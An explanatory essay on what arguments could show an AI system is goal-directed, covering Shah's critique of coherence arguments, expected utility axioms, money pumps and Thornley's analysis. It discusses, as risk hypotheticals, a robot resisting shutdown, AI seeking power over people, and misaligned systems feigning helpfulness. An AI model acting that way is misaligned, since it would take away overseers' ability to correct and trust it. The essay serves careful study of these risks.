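# Which arguments can establish that a system is goal-directed?

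## What does it mean for a system to be goal-directed, and what would an argument have to show?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour well, even in new situations, by asking what would best bring about some outcome. A chess program that finds the winning move in positions it has never encountered fits this description. A stone rolling downhill does not fit, because it stops at the first hollow, so asking how it might best reach the valley would soon give wrong predictions about its path.

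Much of the case for expecting a catastrophe from advanced AI assumes that the AI will be goal-directed. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described one common version in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), calling it the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will end up working against us. In the discussion below the post, Shah accepted this argument for any AI that has goals. He worried that people may treat "very intelligent" and "pursuing a goal" as the same thing, when nobody has shown that they are.

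### Two players of noughts and crosses

Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). One takes the board and the rules as input and runs minimax, a search that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies. The other does no searching and looks up its move in a table that covers every position, which is feasible because the game has only a few thousand positions. If a programmer fills the table with the minimax program's moves, the two programs will play identically in any ordinary game.

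Suppose we reverse the winning condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Given the new rules, the minimax program still plays optimally. The table still supplies the moves that suited the old game, and it loses to almost anyone. The description "it is trying to win" therefore predicts the minimax program's play well in both games, but the table's play only in the original game.

Shah concludes that calling a system goal-directed means predicting what it will do in situations that have not yet come up. The case for AI risk relies on this kind of prediction. For example, people worry that a robot sent to fetch coffee would stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. They can infer this from the robot's goal without having seen a robot do it.

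However, the reversal separates the two players only because the minimax program reads the rules. If its programmer had written the old winning condition into the search itself, the program would keep making threes after the reversal, choosing the same moves as the table and losing just as badly. It would still be searching for a way to bring about an outcome, and a different change would show this. If one square were blocked off, the search could still work out a move, while the table would have no entry for the board. So a system that fails in a new situation may have no goal, or it may have a different goal from the one the observer had in mind.

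One could also argue that the table's goal is to make the moves listed in it. Shah rules out such goals but admits that he has no theory of where to draw the line. He thinks human well-being should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not. A commenter argued that somebody's goal went into making the table. Shah agreed, but replied that this goal need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

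A policy is a rule that says what a system does in every situation it could meet. The two players have the same policy for ordinary games but different policies once the rules can change. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some moment, here the moves so far. An outcome is the resulting state of the world, so many different histories end in the single outcome "noughts has won". A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or histories that rank them and determine the value of gambles between them. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, then a certain draw is worth the same as a coin-toss between winning and losing. Some utility function will fit any behaviour if the numbers attach to histories, so it matters a great deal whether they attach to histories or to outcomes.

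### Behaviour, inner workings or a way of describing?

People who agree about everything the two programs do may still disagree about what "goal-directed" means. People use the term in at least three senses, and often shift from one to another within the same argument.

On the behavioural reading, goal-directedness is a property of a system's whole policy. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, borrow the example of a mouse in a maze. An observer may credit the mouse with the goal of reaching the cheese if that hypothesis predicts its turns well, and several researchers have built numerical measures on this idea. How the mouse works inside is irrelevant, so a lookup table large enough to cover reversed rules, blocked squares and every other variation would be just as goal-directed as the minimax program.

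On the internal reading, whether a system is goal-directed depends instead on how it produces its behaviour, specifically on whether some part of it represents an outcome and that representation helps select actions. Rajcic and Søgaard call such accounts mechanistic, and describe researchers who look for goals among the internal states of a neural network. This reading appeals to people who worry about deception. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objectives may behave helpfully for as long as that serves them. But it is hard to say which inner workings would qualify. Shah thinks that search, which seems the natural candidate, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Many humans are goal-directed even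 though their brains have no built-in goal for choosing actions, while a program that searches its options for one beginning with the letter A is not goal-directed in any sense worth worrying about.

The descriptive reading treats talk of goals as a useful way of describing a system, one that depends partly on who is describing it. Rajcic and Søgaard take this view, denying that goal-directedness can be an objective measure and holding that it indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. A mouse's goal might be a particular piece of cheese, any piece, or just an end to hunger, and it is unclear whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese. In their view, nothing in the mouse settles such questions until somebody chooses a model.

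Shah draws a distinction that I think shows how much hangs on this.

When we say that a system pursues a goal, we may mean that we know so little about the system that this is our best model of it, though a poor one. Or we may mean that the model predicts the system's behavior with high accuracy. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned a team video game by playing against itself. If we know only that it plays well, our best prediction is that it will try to win. But if we also know how it trained, we can predict where it will fail, for instance against an opponent who turns invisible by standing still, a trick it is unlikely to have met in training.

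The risk case applies talk of goals to extreme situations, but we shouldn't expect such talk to hold there if it only marks the limits of our knowledge. The case therefore requires the behavioural reading to be true with some precision. Internal evidence is indirectly relevant, as a reason to expect one policy rather than another in situations that nobody can stage. Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism weakens the case less than it first seems to, because the prediction that a system will resist being switched off can still turn out false even if the choice of model is partly up to the observer.

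### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Decision theory has a precise notion of an agent that pursues something: the expected utility maximiser, which chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences fit this pattern. Their options are lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their four axioms, which in plain words come to this:

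- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option C.

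An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, EU(L) = Σ *p*ₖ·*u*(*O*ₖ), where the lottery L gives outcome *O*ₖ with probability *p*ₖ. In the encyclopedia's example of how to find the utilities, you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once they are chosen, your preferences determine all the other utilities.

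The theorem states only an equivalence. It does not establish that any actual agent satisfies the axioms. Many people violate Independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and they do not seem unreasonable. The theorem also does not establish that violating the axioms leads to bad outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Showing that advanced systems will obey the axioms because violations would lead to losses therefore requires a further argument with its own premises.

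The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky defending the expected utility framework, gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who saves as many lives as his budget allows. An observer can treat Robert as if he put a consistent price on a life, although he may never let himself think of a figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* discuss a related theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. The notes similarly say that the derived numbers need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but add that inference to the best explanation would seem to favour taking them as such. That inference may be fair for people, about whom we already know a good deal, but for an unfamiliar kind of machine,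 whether the numbers are its actual beliefs and desires is part of what an argument has to show.

Finally, the axioms don't limit what the agent cares about, which could be anything from pizza toppings to the future of the galaxy.

### What the risk case needs

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes the risk case by arguing that agents much more intelligent than people, with problematic objectives, would plausibly have reason to seek power over people as a means to those objectives. For this to follow, a system must be more than goal-directed in the bare sense. At least five things have to be true of it.

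Power is useful for changing what happens, so a system has a use for it only if its goals concern outcomes in the world, rather than, say, following a rule or giving an honest answer. The goals must also have a long horizon. The second essay in Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025) gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where hacking into extra computers might help in principle but there may not be time to do it. The goals must be wide in scope too, since extra resources would help little with a goal that a small local change would satisfy completely.

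The system must be competent, which for Carlsmith means that planning drives its behaviour, that it is consistent enough over time to carry a plan through, and that it understands the world well enough to recognise the routes to power. Its goals must also conflict with human interests sharply enough that it prefers seizing power to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have often neglected this comparison with the alternative. He gives the example of an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. She may have many uses for the money and still refrain because she has scruples, fears failure, or likes her job well enough. Carlsmith expects advanced agents to meet his conditions on agency and motivation, or come close, by default. He finds the argument about incentives much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

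A thermostat has some of these properties but lacks others. In the 1940s Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained goal-directedness in terms of feedback. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises their account, a goal-directed system can sense a gap between the current state and a target state, and act to reduce it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does this. Its target is an outcome in the world, and we can predict how it will respond to an open window or a cold night by asking what would bring the room to 20 degrees. But it responds only to the current reading, its target covers only one room, it can operate only a single switch, and it has no conflict with the person who set the dial. A proof that every advanced AI will be goal-directed in this sense would therefore not, by itself, be a reason to fear one.

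### Proof and probability

An argument entails its conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. One possible system, however artificial, that satisfies the premises without being goal-directed is enough to refute a claim of entailment. Other arguments aim only to make the conclusion more probable, and an artificial counterexample does little to weaken them. Their strength depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the system is goal-directed than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is goal-directed after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two likelihoods.

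Suppose an unknown program is equally likely to be Shah's minimax player or his table. A thousand faultless ordinary games would leave the odds at one to one, because both programs would play them identically. But suppose that in the reversed game the minimax player avoids defeat 99 times in 100 and the table 10 times in 100 (the figures are invented). If the unknown program plays one reversed game without losing, the odds are about ten to one that it is the minimax player.

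The distinction resolves much of the dispute over decision theory. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts accepts that obeying the axioms does not logically require goal-directedness. But it argues that systems with something like preferences will be under some pressure to become more goal-directed, though it says the strength of this pressure is unclear. Showing that the axioms don't entail goal-directedness does not refute this weaker claim. Its defenders still have to show, however, that the pressure is large enough to matter. The risk case also requires all five properties at once, so it can be no more probable than the least likely of them.

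People use five kinds of argument to try to show that a system is goal-directed. According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will do worse by its own standards, so a sufficiently advanced system will obey them and maximise expected utility. Theorems about power-seeking assume that a system already has a goal, and people use them to try to show that resources and survival would serve almost any goal it might have. According to arguments from competence, nothing could succeed at long and difficult tasks in a changing world without pursuing goals. Arguments from design and training are based on the demand for systems that get results and on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Arguments from observation are based on what existing systems do in unfamiliar situations and what researchers find when they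 look inside them.

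## Why can any behaviour be described as maximising expected utility?

People who use coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave often start from the claim that an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. If we could spot such a failure in an agent much smarter than us, they argue, the agent could spot it too, and would fix it if the fix were worth the effort. They conclude that the agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and they add that expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

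In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (December 2018), Shah disputed the last step. He argued that every possible policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, and that many possible policies are harmless. His argument is only against the claim that intelligence by itself implies having goals. He treated the claim that people are especially likely to build systems with goals as a separate reason to expect goal-directed AI.

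### A utility function made to fit

Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that for any history *h* we know which action it would take next. We can then define a utility function:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The total utility of a run is the sum of U over all its steps. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, the most possible, while an agent that acts differently at some step collects 0 there. The policy therefore maximises total U, and since its total doesn't depend on how chance events turn out, it also maximises expected total U. If the policy picks some actions at random, U can give 1 to every action it might pick. The policy still reaches the maximum, though other policies tie with it.

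The lookup table for noughts and crosses shows how little it means to maximise a utility function of this kind. The table loses the reversed game, yet it gets a perfect score under the U we build from its own entries. In a game where it makes three moves, it scores 3, while a player who avoids defeat by departing from the table once scores 2.

One commenter on the post called such functions "Texas Sharpshooter" utility functions, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. We have to know what the policy does before we can write U down, so we can't use U to predict what the policy will do. By contrast, the description "it is trying to win" lets us work out moves we haven't yet seen.

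Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) used this construction before Shah's post, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They split a policy into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns the scores into behaviour. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will reproduce any policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. The same policy also results if the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner picks the lowest, or if every reward is zero and the planner follows the policy regardless. So knowing exactly what an agent would do in every state isn't enough to tell whether it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to what it does.

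For this construction, Shah cites *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training agents on a reward function learned from human feedback. They used the construction to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. Suppose we reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Then an optimal agent will stay within H, provided that H isn't empty. Leike and colleagues add that in practice a learned model might be unable to represent this function, or might need too much feedback to learn it. Still, their proof implies that a perfectly aligned agent also maximises a utility function, so maximising one can't be a warning sign by itself.

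### When a deviation pays

U as Shah wrote it has a flaw, which a co-author of the paper he cites pointed out in a comment on his post. Adding up U over a run can reward an agent for disobeying the policy if that makes the run longer.

Suppose that the policy's next action would end the run. An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1. An agent that deviates gets 0 for that step, but the run continues for three more steps, and it gets 3 by following the policy in each of them. So the policy doesn't maximise U, even though we built U to fit it. The co-author corrects this by setting utility to 0 at every step after a deviation, so that an agent that deviates gets 0 in total and following the policy is best again.

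Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite horizon, in which no action ever ends the run, and that either version works in that case. Deviating then lowers the agent's total and can't add any extra steps. Later steps must count for less, since otherwise the total would be infinite whether or not the agent deviated. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent that always obeys gets a total of 10, while one that deviates at the first step gets at most 9.

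Another commenter proposed a steeper discount, in which each step counts for a third of the one before. All later steps together are then worth at most ½, so they can never make up for losing the 1 available now. This discount also repairs the example with the short run:

| Scoring rule | Obey, and the run ends | Deviate once, then obey for three steps |
|---|---|---|
| U as Shah wrote it | 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
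| Utility 0 after any deviation | 1 | 0 |
| Each step worth a third of the last | 1 | 0 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 ≈ 0.48 |

The flaw is therefore a matter of bookkeeping, and Shah's conclusion survives it.

### The robot that only twitches

Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise expected utility without being goal-directed: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a policy made by choosing a random action for each history.

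Shah's twitching robot can maximise a utility function without trying to twitch. One commenter worried that it might seize resources, because a broken robot can't twitch. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but his robot could simply be a random number generator wired to some motors, with nothing in it to guard the power supply. If it breaks down, it was maximising a utility function that gave 1 to breaking down at that moment. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, similarly describes the function as giving 1 to whatever the twitching actually leads to and 0 to anything else.

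The commenter then asked whether a maximiser of twitches would do whatever would free the robot's motors if they jammed and it couldn't twitch for a while. The proposer of the steep discount answered that, in the usual mathematical models, an agent can choose any of its actions at any step. If we drop that assumption, we can choose a function that rewards twitching when twitching is possible and the alphabetically first action when it isn't. Some function will fit the robot's behaviour however we fill in the details.

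Shah argues that these agents could still be intelligent. Part of an agent might predict the future very accurately, and know how to change it, without affecting what the agent does. Anyone who denies that this is intelligence has included goals in the definition of the word. In that case, Shah would argue that we may not want to build superintelligent AI, because other systems could be as useful without the same risks.

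Another objection is that nobody could build a table with a random entry for every possible sequence of sensor readings. A robot with a single yes-or-no sensor could receive more than 10⁹⁰ different sequences over 300 steps. Shah accepts the broader point but notes that one could still build the twitching robot. In any case, the size of the table only affects how likely we are to meet such an agent, and a counterexample to an entailment doesn't have to be likely.

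Shah also doubts that the twitching robot has preferences in the ordinary sense. If we define an agent's preferences as what it would choose given plenty of time to think, we have to decide what a thermostat or a rock would choose. And if the robot has no preferences, it is hard to see what it would mean for a money pump to exploit it.

### What the agent would do in cases that never arise

U covers the agent's hypothetical behaviour as well as its actual behaviour, because the policy does. It assigns values to what the agent would do if a fire broke out or someone reached for the off switch, even if neither ever happens. Under the co-author's correction, every action scores 0 once the agent has deviated from the policy, so in those cases the function no longer favours the policy's next move. With the steep discount, the function favours the policy's move after every history, including those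 with a deviation.

A critic objected that the construction works less well when we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour (what it would do in circumstances that don't arise), which he thought we can often do quite well in practice. Shah conceded that expected utility maximisation is not an empty description of a system whose counterfactual behaviour we know. This concession is puzzling because Shah's argument begins by supposing that we know the entire policy.

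The two statements are consistent if the concession also assumes some limit on which utility functions we may use. Suppose that a delivery robot finds rooms A and B open and goes to A. It would have gone to B if B and C had been open, and to C if A and C had been open. (Suppose too that the robot isn't indifferent between the rooms, since equal utilities would fit any choice.) If utility may depend only on the room where the robot ends up, no utility function fits these choices, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

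If we know only about the actual trip, a utility function on rooms fits if it assigns 1 to A and 0 to the others. If we know all three choices but let utility depend on histories, a function still fits. Entering A when B was the alternative and entering A when C was the alternative are different histories, so the first can score 1 and the second 0. We can rule out a behaviour as utility-maximising only if we know the counterfactual choices and also require utility to depend only on rooms.

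The critic's example was *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in search of food. If we treat food as a limited resource that it has to use efficiently, we can use coherence theorems to make falsifiable claims about the bacterium. Shah agreed that the necessary assumptions are often obvious for a particular system, but he rejects the abstract argument, which starts only from the claim that an AI is intelligent and so has no particular system to make assumptions about. Yudkowsky later replied that training would eliminate odd preferences over histories. This is a reason to restrict which preferences are allowed, so it presupposes that the argument needs such a restriction.

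### An earlier version in philosophy

Philosophers had already run into this problem. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, asked what "utility" and "preference" must mean for decision theory to serve as a theory of practical rationality. Shah found the paper after writing his post and said it contained basically all of the post's technical content.

Dreier thinks it is misleading to tell people to maximise their expected utility. If your preferences violate the axioms, no utility function represents them, so you have nothing to maximise. If they satisfy the axioms, you are already maximising expected utility. He would tell people to focus on the axioms instead.

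But the axioms rule out very little if we may describe the options as finely as we like. Suppose a diner chooses soup over salad on Monday, salad over pasta on Tuesday and pasta over soup on Wednesday. Her preferences seem to go in a circle. She could answer that soup when the alternative is salad is a different option from soup when the alternative is pasta. If we distinguish all her options this way, her choices involve six options and contain no circle. Dreier calls this move fine individuation, and it has the same effect as moving from outcomes to histories in the delivery robot example. He sees that it threatens to make the axioms trivial. He argues that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone, because the options on two occasions are never exactly alike.

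His remedy, as Shah roughly summarises it, is to ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions. If the diner says that soup is just soup to her, her preferences are inconsistent. Her answer gives us a fact about her that we couldn't have got from her choices. For an AI system, we would need comparable evidence about which differences matter to it, and the axioms don't provide any.

### A world without chance

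Shah later offered a plausibility test for readers who suspected his construction was just a trick. He asked how anyone could get from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is about averaging utilities over lotteries, to the conclusion that an AI will take over the world.

He assumes that the case for AI risk should still work if the universe is deterministic and if the agent becomes more intelligent. It should therefore work for an agent in a deterministic universe that can predict everything perfectly. This agent never faces a lottery, so Continuity and Independence don't constrain its choices. That leaves only Completeness and Transitivity, and it would be very strange if catastrophe followed from them.

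Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. With ten outcomes, we could list the agent's choice for each of the 45 possible pairs. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Once we allow lotteries, the agent has infinitely many options, but if it satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are still enough to determine every choice. Those numbers can be anything, and whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes have the high ones.

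This test appeals to intuition and doesn't prove anything. A defender of the abstract argument could say that a perfect predictor is irrelevant because real agents are always uncertain. But then the defender would have to explain why uncertainty makes an agent dangerous when it would be harmless if it knew everything. People usually worry instead that an agent becomes more dangerous as it learns more.

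### What the argument refutes

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, reconstructs Shah's argument and asks whether it is only a disagreement about the meaning of "goal-directed". If any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, we can't infer anything about how a creature will behave from knowing that it does so. Defining "goal-directed" broadly enough to cover all behaviour would not show that AI threatens humanity, because not all behaviour is a threat. The dispute is therefore about what we should expect to happen, whichever definition we choose.

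The argument shows that an intelligent, coherent system isn't necessarily goal-directed, because Shah's agents could be intelligent and coherent without having any goals.

It also doesn't follow that maximising a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. For example, a function might give 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly give 1 to a history in which you needlessly stub your toe. The worst that mistake can cause is a sore toe. The examples that worry people involve functions that are wrong about something much broader, such as whether we care that our experiences reflect reality. Shah thinks that such functions are a small and unusual class, and that all of them would produce goal-directed behaviour.

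However, the argument doesn't show that goal-directed AI is unlikely. Shah fully agrees that nobody would build his strange agents, but he points out that this is an empirical claim about people and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his point about entailment but argues that if it is useful for you to model an agent as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. The twitching robot is compatible with this claim, because you can't learn anything about the robot from such a model that you didn't already need to know to build the model. In a later discussion, Shah said that reinforcement learning with large neural networks was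 likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", to lead to strongly goal-directed systems.

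## Must a system that cannot be exploited maximise expected utility?

Shah objected to the last step of the argument from coherence, where people infer that a system has goals because it maximises expected utility. Other critics reject the earlier steps, which are meant to show that an advanced system will maximise expected utility in the first place:

1. A sufficiently advanced system will avoid sure losses.
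2. Only a system that maximises expected utility avoids sure losses.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently advanced system will maximise expected utility.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is a prediction about what developers will build. Premise 2 sounds like a mathematical claim, and people usually cite theorems for it. Shah showed that every system fits some utility function over whole histories, so premise 2 is trivially true unless preferences concern things like fruit, money or cities.

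In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He reasoned, as Thornley quotes him, that a system can always do this unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

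Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital gives the argument at greater length. Its general idea is that if an agent doesn't defeat its own purposes in some particular way, we can view it as having a corresponding kind of consistency. Yudkowsky admits in a note that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation.

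### Three pennies for the same apple

The simplest money pump exploits preferences that go in a circle. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Every trade gave the agent something it preferred, yet it has an apple again and is three cents poorer. If it had refused all three trades, it would have kept the apple and the money, so it followed a dominated strategy.

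One objection is that the agent could simply refuse ever to pay. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, blocks this objection by also assuming that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some price, perhaps a tiny one, to get X instead of Y.

A system with circular preferences can incur losses even when no trader is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Omohundro, in which someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. That person will waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

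However, this pump only works on cyclic preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that it therefore falls short of defending Transitivity, which preferences can violate without being cyclic. For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but be indifferent between A and C. A commenter on Thornley's post showed how to exploit this agent too. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B, and pays another dollar for A. It then accepts a trader's offer of C plus a dollar in exchange for A, because it likes A and C equally and gains a dollar. It ends up with C again and one dollar less than it started with.

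Another objection is that these victims are short-sighted. According to *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, the agent in the standard pump behaves as if each choice were its last. If it looked at the whole series of trades, it could see that it was about to pay for its own apple.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) answers with a money pump that works on agents that look ahead. We can build one from the same three foods. The trader first offers an apple for a penny. If the agent declines, the trader offers a free carrot, and if the agent declines that too, it may choose between a free banana and a free apple. The agent reasons backwards from this last choice, where it would take the banana, since it prefers bananas to apples. At the second step it would therefore take the carrot, which it prefers to a banana. So its first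 choice is between an apple for a penny and a free carrot, and it buys the apple, which it could have had for free by declining both offers and then choosing the apple.

The agent could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but it would then have to take the apple at the last step, when it would rather have the banana. Philosophers call sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against it. In this pump, an agent with circular preferences must either lose money or act against one of its preferences.

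### Paying to move a switch back and forth

Yudkowsky also describes a pump for agents that violate Independence, based on a version of Allais's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires *u*($1m) > 0.9·*u*($5m), and the second requires 0.5·*u*($1m) < 0.45·*u*($5m), which simplifies to *u*($1m) < 0.9·*u*($5m).

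Suppose a trader is about to toss a coin. On heads you get nothing. On tails your prize depends on a switch: you get $1 million if it is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives you a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives you a 45% chance of $5 million. You prefer B, so you pay a cent to move the switch. The coin lands tails. A now gives you $1 million for certain, which you prefer to a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another cent to move the switch back. You have spent two cents and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, you would have wasted one cent.

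An agent that foresees the second payment can leave the switch alone and keep both cents. It then has to accept the gamble it liked less before the toss, but it avoids a sure loss. So an argument for Independence needs, besides this example, some reason why an agent shouldn't plan around its later choices, or why such planning would also count as a failure.

### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite for the claim that only expected utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and none of them states that claim.

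| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
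| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another equivalence of this kind | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can induce an agent to accept a guaranteed loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them in the wrong way | They constrain beliefs but not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities | It doesn't mention preferences or dominated strategies |
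| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances | It assumes Completeness and Transitivity |

Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of a Dutch book. Suppose you think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. I offer you 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. You value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so you accept, and you lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin lands. The example shows that you should correct your probabilities, but not how you should rank apples against oranges, or whether you have to rank them at all.

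Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind his essay. In an invented example, a farmer has to choose a crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. Wheat has a utility of 6 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, barley has 3 and 5, and oats have 2 and 1. Oats are dominated, because barley is better in either kind of summer. Wheat maximises expected utility if the probability of a wet summer is above ½, barley does if it is below ½, and oats never do. So each undominated crop is the best choice for some probability of a wet summer.

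But the example starts from utilities. The theorem gives probabilities that fit an agent whose results in each circumstance we can already write down as numbers. Thornley points out that if the farmer cannot rank some of the results, we can't write down the numbers the proof needs.

Thornley finds a similar fault in an earlier paper, from 2007, in which Omohundro claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro ignores Completeness and Continuity, and equates having no circular preferences with having transitive ones.

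This leaves the money pumps, whose conclusions aren't theorems, because each pump relies on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley reports that Gustafsson's pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the whole case depends on the pump for Completeness.

### When the agent has no preference

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between X and Y without being indifferent between them, and that slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases. This is a reply to the argument that any agent that makes choices satisfies completeness, because it prefers X if it reliably picks X over Y and must be indifferent if it sometimes picks each.

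Suppose you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars. If someone adds a dollar to one of them, you will want that one. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which Completeness rules out. Philosophers call this test the small improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and concludes that the arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

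Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no reason to refuse, so it may accept. The trader then offers A− in exchange for B, and again the agent may accept. It now has the egg it started with, but one dollar less.

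However, the agent's preferences allow this loss without requiring it. The agent could keep A, or accept B and then keep B, without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. If it has given up A for B, it then won't take A−, because it prefers A to A−.

Thornley argues that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from later choices. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of B and C isn't worse than A. Now suppose the rule forbids B for being worse than A, and the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so the agent would never have moved on. By contrast,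 the agent with circular preferences could save its penny only by taking something it liked less.

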